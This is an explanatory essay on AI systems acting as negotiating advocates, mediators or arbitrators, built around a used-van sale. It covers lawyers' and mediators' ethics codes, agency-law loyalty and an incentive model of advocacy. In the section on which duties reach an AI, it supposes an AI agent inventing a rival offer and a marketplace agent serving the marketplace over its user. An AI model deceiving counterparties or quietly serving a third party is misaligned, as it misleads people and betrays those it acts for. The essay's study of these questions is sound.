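# AI as Partisan Advocate or Neutral Arbiter in Negotiations and Disputes

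## What separates an advocate, a mediator and an adjudicator?

People negotiating or disputing a deal often bring in someone else. An advocate, such as a lawyer or sales agent, bargains for one side. A mediator helps both sides find terms they accept. An adjudicator, such as a judge or arbitrator, hears both sides and decides who is right. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties agree to obey. American professional bodies write separate rules for these roles. For example, a model rule for lawyers from CPR, a dispute-resolution institute, distinguishes a neutral's work from representing a client and from judging, and attaches different duties to it.

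AI systems now do some of this work. Most are language models, which are trained on text and converse and act by producing text.

An advocate is a person or software agent that advances one party's interests against or alongside another party's. Lawyers use the word more narrowly. The North Carolina State Bar's *Preamble* to its rules of conduct distinguishes the advocate, who zealously asserts a client's position in an adversary system, from the negotiator, who seeks a result that favours the client within the limits of honest dealing. Both take a side, so both are advocates in the broad sense. A neutral helps resolve a dispute without taking a side. Some neutrals are mediators, who help the parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. Others are adjudicators, who make decisions that bind the parties.

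### The sale of a van

Suppose someone is selling a used van and will take no less than $12,000, and a buyer will pay at most $15,000. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale. The surplus is the total gain from reaching an agreement, here $3,000.

If a seller hires an agent to bargain, the seller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The buyer is the counterparty, the person or agent on the other side. The reservation price is usually the most important thing a principal tells an agent, and the agent can do harm by ignoring it. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a test in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and their AI agent agreed to pay $900.

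The price only divides the surplus, but other terms can enlarge it. If handing the van over early costs the seller $300 and is worth $800 to the buyer, early handover adds $500 to the surplus, however the two sides divide it. Negotiation researchers call bargaining over the split distributive, and bargaining that enlarges the total integrative. An agent may be good at one and poor at the other. For this reason, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a tournament between AI negotiators, scored the value an agent claimed for itself separately from the value it created with its counterparty.

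A larger total surplus does not guarantee that everyone gains. If the seller hands the van over early for nothing extra, the surplus rises by $500 but the seller is $300 worse off. If the buyer pays an extra $500 for the early handover, the seller ends up $200 better off and the buyer $300 better off. Only the second deal is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

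Negotiators miss such trades fairly often. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which one agreement in five failed to deliver something that both sides wanted. This happens partly because a good package of terms is hard to find, and partly because negotiators fear that the other side will exploit what they disclose. For example, a buyer with a deadline keeps quiet about it while the price is still being negotiated, because a seller who knew could hold out for more. The seller then never learns that the buyer would pay for an early handover.

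Surplus measures only the buyer's and seller's gains, in dollars. Aggregate welfare is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone affected, including people outside the dispute, such as neighbours who breathe the van's exhaust or a rival buyer who needed the van to keep a job. A sale can leave both seller and buyer better off and still lower aggregate welfare. Dollars are also a rough measure of the buyer's and seller's own wellbeing, since $500 may be a month's groceries to one and mean very little to the other.

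Some time after the sale, the buyer asks for money back because the mileage reading was wrong, and the seller refuses. They are now in a dispute rather than making a deal. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a dispute as a negotiation that centres on a perceived wrong, where one side makes a claim and the other rejects it. It adds that disputes are more heated than ordinary bargaining and that the parties become entrenched more easily. Walking away before the sale would have left both of them where they started, but walking away now leaves the buyer with a grievance and a van that doesn't match the seller's description.

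### Interests, information and control

Three things separate the roles: whose interests the agent serves, what private information it receives, and who controls the outcome.

An advocate serves one party, its principal, and has a duty of loyalty to act for that party's benefit and not for itself or others. Loyalty does not allow it to treat the other side however it likes. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. They also use "principal" for several parties at once, including Anthropic, the business that builds a product on Claude, and the person using the product. A van seller who bargains through an agent in an online marketplace's app may therefore share that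 agent with the marketplace, which could care more about a quick sale than a high price. Human agents have such conflicts too, but the second principal is easier to overlook when the agent is software.

A neutral, such as a mediator or arbitrator, does not represent any of the parties. Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 2.4* requires a lawyer serving in either role to tell any party without a lawyer that the neutral is not representing them. People evidently get this wrong, because a friendly professional who listens to your side is easy to mistake for your own lawyer. There is little reason to think a friendly chatbot would be harder to mistake.

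Yang and Nyarko describe neutrality differently, as a duty their AI intermediary owes to both parties at once. The two descriptions require mostly the same conduct from a mediator. They fit an adjudicator less well, because an adjudicator also has responsibilities to people other than the parties. *The Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* (2004), from the American Arbitration Association and the American Bar Association, says arbitrators have serious responsibilities to the public as well as to the parties, since arbitration is part of how a society determines legal rights. A judge's first commitment is to the law. The *Code of Conduct for United States Judges*, reproduced by the Texas Center for Legal Ethics, warns judges against being swayed by partisan interests or public clamour.

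The roles also differ in how they handle private information. An advocate hears one party's secrets and keeps them from the other. A mediator may hear both parties' secrets, often in separate meetings. This is much of what makes a mediator useful, because someone who knows what each side really wants can spot a trade that neither side can see. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, bar a mediator from passing on anything learned in a private session, directly or indirectly, unless the person who disclosed it consents. An AI mediator can be given private information directly, as when Hale and Gratch gave theirs access to how much each disputant cared about each issue.

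An adjudicator should have hardly any private information. *N.C. Can. Ethics Arbi., III*, North Carolina's canon on how arbitrators communicate with the parties, bars an arbitrator from discussing a case with one party while the other is absent. It makes exceptions for matters such as setting a hearing date, and the parties can agree to other arrangements. The rule probably exists because a party cannot answer an argument it has never heard, and the losing party cannot refuse the result.

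The three roles also differ in who controls the outcome. An advocate's principal can keep the final say or delegate it within limits, but either way there is no deal until the counterparty agrees. In mediation, both parties keep a veto. Mediators call this self-determination, the parties' right to decide freely whether and on what terms to settle, and it is the first standard in the mediators' code. An adjudicator doesn't need anyone to agree to the result, but does need authority that somebody granted beforehand. The US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS) *Code of Professional Responsibility for Arbitrators of Labor-Management Disputes* uses this prior authority to distinguish arbitration from mediation in labour disputes. Arbitrators, unlike mediators, have authority in advance to decide the issues or make formal recommendations.

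The power to decide a dispute does not by itself make someone a neutral adjudicator. Some labour disputes go to boards that have a neutral member, a member for the employer and a member for the union. The two partisan members take part in the decision while openly favouring a side, and the labour arbitrators' code exempts them from its rules.

An AI acting as the van seller's advocate would know the $12,000 floor and keep it secret, push the price towards $15,000, and offer early handover only in return for money. In the later dispute over the mileage, it would argue, without lying, that the seller owes little or nothing. An AI mediator could hear both limits in private, learn that the buyer is in a hurry, and suggest early handover at a somewhat higher price without revealing either limit. In the dispute, it might propose a partial refund, which either party could refuse. An AI adjudicator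 would examine what the seller stated about the mileage, hear both sides on the same evidence, and decide whether the seller owes the buyer anything. If so, it would set a sum that the seller must pay even if they disagree. It would ordinarily have no role in setting the van's price, since neither party has a right to a good bargain.

Conduct that is proper in one of these jobs can be misconduct in another. Philosophers use the term role morality for the view that holding a role can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong, or forbid acts that would otherwise be allowed. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, an article on an American Bar Association ethics opinion, gives the example of puffing, the kind of exaggeration that bargainers expect of each other. Lawyers have some licence to puff when they negotiate for a client but none when they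 mediate, because the parties rely on a neutral for a straight assessment. If the seller's lawyer exaggerates by telling the buyer that the seller will never go below $14,000, an experienced buyer discounts the claim, but a mediator who said the same thing would betray the buyer's trust.

### Holding a role and assisting someone who holds it

An AI that suggests counter-offers to the van's seller is assisting a human negotiator, while an AI that makes the counter-offers is itself the negotiator. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI help in bargaining by who makes the decision. An Advisor proposes a move and the human decides. A Coach waits for the human to propose a move and then criticises it. A Delegate, the only one of the three that holds the role of negotiator, makes the move itself while the human watches.

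Their experiment suggests that the difference affects results as well as responsibility. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with the same language model behind all three kinds of help. Participants preferred the Advisor (44%) to the Delegate (19%), yet the groups' total surplus rose significantly only when they had access to the Delegate. People who received advice often altered or ignored it and went back to the sort of trades that people make unaided. Leaving the decision to a human can help if the human catches the model's mistakes, but in this game people mostly rejected advice that would have increased the gains. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds beyond this one stylised game.

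AI is already used in all three roles, though sometimes only as an assistant. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents acted as advocates, buying and selling belongings for 69 employees without their sign-off on the deals. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, a language model acted as a mediator, interviewing each side privately after a bargain and proposing a new one that took effect only if both accepted. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced an "AI arbitrator" that assists human arbitrators, who review, confirm and issue every award in the construction cases open to it.

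In practice, it can be unclear whether a human or the AI holds the role. An arbitrator who signs whatever the software drafts is an arbitrator in name only, and a seller who taps "approve" on every counter-offer almost has a Delegate. Existing duties already apply to a human who really holds the role, but if the AI holds it, someone has to work out which of those duties carry over and who is responsible for a breach.

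Separating the three roles requires knowing how their duties differ, why they differ, and how much reasoning about total welfare each role allows. The seller's advocate might see that giving up $300 of the seller's money would bring the buyer $800, and an adjudicator might notice that the buyer needs a refund far more than the seller needs the cash, but it is not obvious that either may act on this. It is also an open question whether one system may switch between partisan and neutral work. A human lawyer can't argue for the buyer and mediate the same dispute at the same time, but software can do both at once. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, one OpenAI model played the aggrieved buyer while, in the sessions with an AI mediator, two other OpenAI models did the mediating.

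## How do the duties of an advocate differ from those of a neutral?

The main rules for American lawyers are the American Bar Association's (ABA's) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which take effect only when a state adopts them, usually with changes. Mediators have the Model Standards that the American Arbitration Association, the ABA and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted in 2005, which were still in circulation in spring 2026. Family and divorce mediators have their own newer standards, which a task force approved in May 2025, according to AFCC's *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025). For adjudicators, most of the relevant duties are in the commercial arbitrators' code and the federal judges' code.

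| | Lawyer as advocate | Mediator | Arbitrator or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | The client's | Both parties', without favour | Neither party's as such; the law or the contract governs |
| What to keep secret | Nearly everything about the client's case | Whatever one side discloses in private, unless that side consents | Deliberations, and the decision until both sides receive it |
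| What one may say | Bluffs about price and intentions, but no false statements of material fact | No bluffs and no knowing misrepresentation | Nothing that shows a closed mind or reveals the result early |
| Private contact with one side | Constant with the client; with an opponent who has a lawyer, normally only through that lawyer | Routine, and both sides know about it | Generally off limits on the substance of the case |
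| Responsibility for a fair result | None, beyond not assisting a client's crime or fraud | For a fair process; the parties choose the terms | For both the hearing and the decision |

### Loyalty and secrecy

Several of the Model Rules make up a lawyer's duty of loyalty. The lawyer must avoid conflicting commitments, work diligently, keep the client informed, and let the client decide whether to settle. If the van's buyer offers $13,000, the seller's lawyer ordinarily has to pass the offer on, even if the lawyer feels sure that another day of bargaining would bring $14,000. But under a comment on the diligence rule, lawyers don't have to press for every possible advantage, and they can treat the other side courteously without failing the client.

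Under Rule 1.6, a lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to the representation, including what the lawyer learns from other people. The exceptions are narrow. A lawyer who learns that the van's brakes are about to fail may reveal this to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but the rule does not require it.

Rule 4.1 can turn that permission into a duty. It requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 prohibits the disclosure. If the seller is defrauding the buyer by hiding the brake problem, the lawyer must disclose it if Rule 1.6 permits. Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1* also exempts disclosures that Rule 1.6 makes discretionary, so a Kansas lawyer in the same position could choose whether to tell the buyer.

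### Bluffing and lying about the van

Rule 4.1 also forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. On its face, the rule would prohibit a lawyer from telling the buyer that the seller will never go below $14,000 when the seller would accept $12,000. Few facts matter more to a buyer than the seller's lowest price.

The lawyer knows the claim about $14,000 is false, but making it ordinarily doesn't breach the rule. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”* quotes the rule's second comment, which relies on "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". Under those conventions, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept are ordinarily not statements of material fact.

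Ethics committees have applied this to bottom lines. California's committee allowed a lawyer to overstate what a client needs in order to settle, according to Ezel, a website that summarises ethics opinions. The committee reasoned that anyone bargaining at arm's length should expect the other side to hide its real goals, but it condemned misstatements about a client's income or the available insurance cover. *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2024) discusses another committee's opinion, which treated a false cost figure as a lie about a material fact because the negotiator knew the true cost was only $20 per employee.

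The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* makes a workable distinction between permissible posturing and specific, verifiable false claims. Under this test, the seller's lawyer may call $15,000 a fair price and insist that the seller won't take less than $14,000. The lawyer may not say that the van has done 60,000 miles when the service records show 90,000, or that somebody else offered $14,500 this morning when nobody did.

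The invented offer is the hardest of these to tell apart from a bluff because, like the false floor, it is meant to persuade the buyer that a lower bid will fail. But whether an offer was made is a fact that someone could check. Bargainers expect each other to exaggerate their resolve but not to make up events.

A lawyer can also say nothing. The Kansas rule's first comment, like the ABA's, requires truthfulness but generally imposes no duty to tell an opponent relevant facts. When the buyer asks for the seller's lowest price, the seller's lawyer can decline to answer, and confidentiality normally requires the lawyer to do so. But the comments published by Washington Courts count partly true but misleading statements, and some omissions, as misrepresentations when they amount to false statements. Saying "It passed its inspection in March" would be a misrepresentation if the van failed another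 inspection in June.

Fraud and misrepresentation law applies alongside professional rules. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a training handout on negotiation, points out that it can make a lawyer liable whether or not the bar acts. Fraud law also applies to a seller who bargains without a lawyer. A seller who stays quiet about a worn gearbox may be liable under one state's law but not another's.

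The convention about bluffing is harder to defend when the listener is a first-time buyer who takes "never below $14,000" literally and pays that price. The word "ordinarily" in the comment leaves some room for such cases, but it gives a negotiator little guidance on when a bluff becomes a lie. The rule also does not settle the moral question of whether taking a side can justify deceiving someone at all.

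An advocate may bluff to a mediator about a client's bottom line. In a 2006 ethics opinion, which Ezel also summarises, an ABA committee decided that the standard stays the same when a mediator shuttles between parties in separate rooms. Suppose the seller's lawyer tells the mediator that the floor is $14,000, and the buyer's lawyer says that the ceiling is $13,000. A mediator who believes both will conclude that no deal is possible, although the real limits leave $3,000 of surplus. Human mediators know that lawyers may bluff, so they probe the numbers, but an AI mediator that treats private statements as reliable would miss the deal.

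### How far a mediator may steer

The mediators' standards define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. A mediator who cannot be impartial should decline the case, and one who loses impartiality midway should withdraw. The standards also call for self-determination, which means that the parties make free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. The American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution warn mediators not to undermine self-determination for the sake of higher settlement rates or larger fees. A mediator shouldn't accept a fee that depends on the result, because it would reward the mediator for pushing the parties into any settlement at all.

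The word "informed" is difficult to apply. Suppose the buyer in the mileage dispute is about to accept $200, and a court would probably award $2,000. The buyer's own lawyer would have to tell the buyer that. The standards state that a mediator cannot personally ensure that a party's choice is free and informed, and suggest making parties aware, where appropriate, that they can consult other professionals. A mediator can therefore tell the buyer to get legal advice. Mediators have argued for decades about whether a mediator should also mention the likely award.

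Leonard Riskin, an American law professor, supplied the terms for this argument in 1996. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk, asks questions and leaves judgments about the merits to them. An evaluative mediator assesses the strengths of each case, predicts what a court would do and may propose or press for particular terms. Riskin combined this distinction with a second, between defining the problem narrowly and broadly, to form a four-part grid.

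In the mileage dispute, a narrow, evaluative mediator would tell the parties that a small-claims judge would probably award about $2,000. A narrow, facilitative one would ask each party what they think a judge would do, and why. A broad, evaluative mediator might learn that the seller runs a garage and propose two years of free servicing instead of cash. A broad, facilitative one would ask what the buyer needs the van for and wait to see whether servicing comes up.

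Critics, including the mediation scholars Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love, replied that "evaluative mediation" is a contradiction in terms. An assessment of the merits nearly always helps one side, and a party who hears an unfavourable one has less reason to trust the mediator with secrets. This is a serious worry, but withholding an assessment also helps someone, in the example the seller, who saves $1,800. Riskin later moved away from the facilitative and evaluative labels, preferring to ask how directive a mediator is. An evaluation can increase a party's control over the outcome if the party wants the information and remains free to ignore it.

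Mediators' practice seems to vary with the setting. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Mediators in business and small-claims cases tended to be more directive, which the researchers attributed to their ties with courts, while divorce and workplace mediators kept to a facilitative role. Thirteen of the 21 used private meetings, where they could ask awkward questions, such as whether a party could pay the sum being discussed. Asking this makes an agreement more realistic without telling anyone what to agree to. The study is small and relies on mediators' own descriptions of their work, and some admitted to departing from their training when a case seemed to call for it.

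An AI that drafts a complete settlement, as Yang and Nyarko's did, is fairly directive on this spectrum. Either party can refuse the draft, but it becomes a starting point that the parties have to argue against.

### What makes an adjudicator different

An adjudicator has to make the decision that an evaluative mediator only predicts. The commercial arbitrators' code therefore places duties on arbitrators that would make little sense for a mediator. Arbitrators must decide all the issues that the parties submit and no others, exercise independent judgment, and not delegate the decision to anyone else. They may suggest that the parties discuss settlement but may not press them into it. The judges' code gives everyone with a legal interest in a case a right to be heard.

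The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a well-known explanation of what ties such duties together. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published posthumously in 1978, he classified ways of making decisions by how the people affected take part in them. People vote in elections and negotiate contracts. In adjudication, they present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Fuller thought that this form of participation defines adjudication, and that anything that makes it meaningless damages the whole process.

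The ban on private contact follows from this, and so does the demand for an open mind, because arguing before a judge who has already decided is pointless. A judge who rules on a ground that neither side raised causes a subtler version of the same problem, because both parties spoke but neither addressed the point that decided the case.

Fuller's account also helps explain why nobody asks a judge to set the van's price. To argue for a decision, a party needs a principle that could support it. A buyer who says "I want it for $12,500" is making a demand, but one who says "you told me it had done 60,000 miles" is claiming a right, and evidence and argument can bear on that claim.

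Other problems are hard to adjudicate because their parts depend on each other. Fuller called these polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere. One of his examples was a collector who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. How much a museum wants one painting depends on which others it will get, so the museums can't sensibly argue about the paintings one at a time. Negotiation suits such problems better because the parties can bargain over all the parts together.

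Courts do take on polycentric problems, however. In 1976, the law professor Abram Chayes described American judges who supervised the reform of schools and prisons for years, with many parties and constantly changing orders. Fuller's account works better as an ideal than as a description of everything courts do, but it fits the mileage dispute closely. An AI that predicted judges' rulings perfectly from a case file would still fall short of that ideal if the parties' arguments could not change its answer.

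### Which of these duties reach an AI?

Professional rules bind people who hold a licence or an appointment, so a state bar can suspend a lawyer but not a language model. A lawyer who uses a model is still bound by the rules, and Rule 8.4 prohibits lawyers from breaking them through someone else.

The rule on lying still leaves a gap, because it applies only to statements that a lawyer knows are false. The State Bar of Arizona stresses that this means actual knowledge, so negligence isn't enough. Suppose the seller's lawyer lets an AI agent handle the messages, and the agent invents a rival offer of $14,500. If the lawyer didn't know the offer was invented, they haven't broken the rule, though they may have broken a separate and vaguer duty to supervise. If the seller uses the agent without a lawyer, the professional rules don't apply.

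Agency law applies more broadly, to people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal) and under that person's control, including lawyers and estate agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses it to analyse software that carries out tasks for a user. The legal duty of loyalty forbids a human agent from profiting personally from the principal's transactions, supporting an adverse party in them, competing with the principal, or using the principal's confidential information for other purposes.

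These prohibitions exist mainly because human agents have interests of their own. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, but argues that they can still fail their users by deceiving them or using confidential information in ways they never asked for. The companies that supply these agents also have revenue to earn, so a marketplace's agent that hurries the van's seller into a sale is disloyal even if the software has no interests of its own.

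Loyalty also helps an agent interpret incomplete instructions. A seller who says "get me a good price, and don't take too long" hasn't said whether they would prefer $13,000 today or a likely $14,000 next week, and no seller could spell out every such case in advance. Under agency law, the agent should infer what the principal would reasonably want, and loyalty stops the agent from filling the gaps to suit itself or a third party. Kolt notes that developers could also build agents that remain uncertain about their user's goals and so ask more often. But a seller who must answer a question before every counter-offer has delegated very little of the bargaining.

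Kolt describes several possible rules for the duty itself. One could require an agent to disclose facts that might create a conflict of interest, and another could require it to keep information confidential where revealing it would hurt the user. A presumption of disloyalty could also require agents to explain how their actions served the user. This presumption is the most ambitious rule and perhaps the hardest to apply, because models' explanations of their own behaviour are not always accurate. Kolt notes that finding out what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports this faithfully, is an open scientific question.

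None of this makes the software a fiduciary, someone who legally owes another person this kind of loyalty. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) explain that the law doesn't fit software because legal agency requires both the principal and the agent to consent, and software can't consent. Agency law also disciplines agents through lost pay, damages and other penalties, which have no effect on a program. Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid. They want developers to train AI agents to respect loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, two ideas they found missing from computer science's standard theory of agents.

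They also warn that treating software as a legal agent could let companies avoid liability. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That would have left the customer with a claim against a program with no money. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

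These scholars disagree less than it first appears. Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, accepts that the usual tools of agency law, such as incentives and penalties, work poorly on AI, and all three want loyalty built into the design. They differ more over what else to rely on. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, while Desai and Riedl put more trust in the systems that already support online commerce, including the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. For example, a marketplace's payment system could block any sale of the van below $12,000, whatever the AI agent had agreed to. That would protect the seller from one kind of mistake better than a duty could. It would not help if the agent accepted $12,500 from a buyer who would have paid $15,000, which is the kind of failure loyalty is meant to prevent.

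Desai and Riedl also criticise Kolt for neglecting the person on the other side. Agency law protects third parties because few people would deal with an agent whose principal could keep the good contracts and disown the bad ones. If the seller's agent appears to have authority and agrees to $13,000, the seller will usually have to honour the deal. A human agent who hides the existence of a principal from the buyer becomes personally liable on the contract, and so has a good reason to disclose it. An AI agent that poses as the van's owner has no such reason and no money to pay damages, so a person or a company would have to bear the duty to disclose or the liability for not doing so.

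In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes such a shift. He argues that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, so an assistant could favour an advertiser without the user knowing. Under his proposal, an assistant would have to disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and put the user's interests ahead of keeping them engaged. He answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by saying that the duty could rest with the companies that design and deploy the assistant.

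Erickson bases the duty on humanlike design. If a company builds an assistant that seems to listen and advise, its users will reasonably rely on it as they would on an adviser. This argument is strong for a chatbot that talks a seller through an offer, but it seems weaker for an agent that only exchanges bids with another program, though a seller depends on that agent at least as much. For negotiation, a better basis is probably the one agency law already uses, which is that someone has handed over power they can't easily monitor.

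The duty of loyalty suits neutrals less well. A mediator works for two adverse parties at once, so a duty not to support an adverse party makes no sense. Garcia Ayala and colleagues write that when AI assists mediators, someone must decide whose values take priority among the lead mediator, any co-mediator, the parties, the institution hosting the process and the client paying for it. Any choice will put the AI at odds with at least one of them. An AI mediator needs to be impartial and to keep both sides' information confidential, and the case for those duties comes from the mediators' standards rather than agency law.

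While the law is still developing, the closest thing many AI agents have to a professional code is a document their developer wrote. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a stricter standard of honesty than lawyers face in negotiation. Under it, Claude should not tell even white lies or create false impressions with technically true statements. Claude could keep the seller's $12,000 floor secret, but it could hardly tell the buyer, as a lawyer might, that the floor was $14,000.

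OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a commitment that resembles loyalty, to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It also explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

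OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including honesty and transparency, faithfulness to human intent, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The sale affects the van's buyer, so care in this sense extends to counterparties, though it is a much weaker duty than representing them.

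These values could conflict over a bluff. An agent that knows the seller's floor is $12,000 isn't being honest if it says $14,000. Yet the professional norms of negotiation tolerate that statement from a lawyer, and a seller might well want the agent to make it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. A false floor price would be a better example, since honesty counts against it and the seller's wishes count in favour.

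## What justifies taking one side, and does it cover AI?

The bar's rules ordinarily allow a lawyer to bluff about the lowest price the seller will accept, but that doesn't make the bluff right. Defenders of partisanship mostly argue either that opposing partisans help a tribunal find the truth or that people are entitled to have someone on their side. Both arguments developed around court cases, but a great deal of bargaining, including the sale of a van, happens outside court.

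### Truth and loyalty

The best-known version of the argument from truth comes from a 1958 report on lawyers' responsibilities by Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall. They argued that an arbitrator who tries to decide a case without advocates has to build both sides' cases alone. Early on, the facts start to look like a familiar kind of dispute, and from then on the arbitrator notices evidence that fits and overlooks evidence that doesn't. Advocates guard against this by keeping two readings of the case open until the arbitrator has explored both.

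In the mileage dispute, an arbitrator who learns that the seller runs a garage might soon decide that this is an ordinary case of a wound-back odometer. The seller's advocate has a reason to keep looking, and might find an invoice showing that a previous owner replaced the whole dashboard.

Fuller and Randall thought this defence justified partisan zeal in open court, where an opponent can answer it and a judge can discount it. They did not think the defence gave lawyers the same freedom when advising clients in private.

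The argument from loyalty starts with the client's autonomy. People have a right to pursue their lawful aims, and the law is too complicated for most of them to do so alone. A lawyer who helps only clients whose aims seem admirable is deciding how other people should live. In 1976 the legal philosopher Charles Fried compared the lawyer to a friend, who may put one person's interests ahead of a stranger's without having to show that this is best for everyone.

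This explains why the seller may hire someone who wants a high price. It does less to justify giving the buyer a false minimum price, because the buyer has autonomy too, and a buyer who pays $14,000 believing the seller would otherwise walk away has decided based on false information.

### The adversary system excuse

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom described the problem in 1975 as one of role-differentiated behaviour, meaning that people in a role set aside considerations that would otherwise matter morally. Some of this is acceptable, as when parents favour their own children. But Wasserstrom thought lawyers carried it too far and lived in a simplified moral world where they never had to ask whether a client's cause deserved to win. He accepted this in criminal defence but doubted it was justified in most other legal work. He also worried that years of such work would make lawyers competitive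 and ruthless in the rest of their lives.

The usual reply is that the adversary system as a whole produces good results, so a lawyer who plays a part in it properly isn't to blame for the harm. Luban's *The adversary system excuse* breaks this kind of excuse into a chain of justifications. The lawyer justifies an act by a duty, the duty by the role, the role by the adversary system, and the system by the good it does, so the excuse for the act can be no stronger than the case for the system.

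Luban finds that case fairly weak. Nobody has shown that adversarial trials get at the truth better than trials run by an investigating judge, and this would be hard to show because researchers rarely know what happened in a contested case. The claim is also doubtful because each lawyer tries to keep out evidence that hurts the client, even when it is true. The appeal to rights works better in criminal trials, where a zealous defence protects a lone defendant from the state, than in civil cases, where the other side is a person who has rights too. That leaves the pragmatic argument that the system does its job about as well as the alternatives and would be hard to replace.

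That is a reason to keep the system, but only a slight excuse for harming someone within it. It might excuse a bluff that costs the buyer $1,000, but it would not excuse staying silent about failing brakes.

Another way to defend the lawyer is to deny that the act was a lie and call it "posturing" or "advocacy" instead. Applbaum argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* that this renaming doesn't work. A role can make a new description of an act true, but the old description remains true, and the effect on the other person is the same. One of Applbaum's cases is the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the Revolution. He could say of each killing that he was only carrying out a sentence, but he had still killed someone. Likewise, the buyer still lost $1,000 because of the false floor, even if the lawyer calls it "posturing".

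Applbaum also considers defences based on consent and on the rules of the game, and finds them weaker than adversaries suppose. Still, consent seems to help justify bluffing between two car dealers who haggle every week, since they have more or less agreed to it, as poker players have. A first-time buyer hasn't agreed to it, so consent doesn't help justify bluffing them.

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes two generations of this debate. The first mostly agreed with Applbaum that lawyers must still justify their acts in ordinary moral terms, whatever their professional rules and roles. Later scholars drew more on political philosophy, and some justified advocacy by appeal to legitimacy instead of truth. On this view, people who disagree deeply need a way to settle disputes that the loser can accept, and having an advocate helps the loser accept the result.

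### Why two opposed investigators may find more

In *Advocates*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) formalized the argument from truth in terms of incentives to look for evidence. Their version doesn't rely on judges having closed minds. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model compactly in *Sequential Advocacy*.

A decision-maker can choose A, choose B, or keep to a default between them. A good reason for A exists with probability α, and a good reason for B exists independently with the same probability. Searching for one requires effort K from an investigator. If the reason exists, the search finds hard evidence with probability q, so a search succeeds with overall probability x = αq. The decision-maker picks A if the only evidence favours A, B if the only evidence favours B, and the default if there is evidence for both or neither.

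The decision-maker can't check how hard an investigator worked. The people involved can see the evidence, but it is too hard to prove to an outsider for a contract to depend on it. A contract can therefore tie pay only to the decision. A flat fee would give an investigator no financial reason to investigate.

Suppose a single investigator's first search finds evidence for A. If the second finds evidence for B, the two cancel out and the decision goes back to the default. The investigator is then paid the same as one who found nothing.

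Suppose an arbitrator in the mileage dispute can award a full refund of $2,000, a partial refund of $1,000, or no refund, and the partial refund is the default. There is a 50% chance that evidence exists for the buyer and the same chance for the seller. A search for one side's evidence costs $60 and finds it 80% of the time if it exists, so the chance of success is x = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The arbitrator pays one investigator $250 whenever the result differs from the default.

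| | No search | One side searched | Both sides searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a result other than the default | 0% | 40% | 48% |
| Expected pay | $0 | $100 | $120 |
| Cost of searching | $0 | $60 | $120 |
| Expected gain | $0 | $40 | $0 |

The 48% comes from 2x(1 − x), the chance that exactly one of two searches succeeds. The second search costs $60 and adds only $20 of expected pay, so the investigator stops after the first. In 16% of disputes, both sides have findable evidence, but the arbitrator sees only half of it and leans the wrong way. In another 24%, the only findable evidence is on the side nobody searched. In total, 40% of disputes end differently than they would after a full search.

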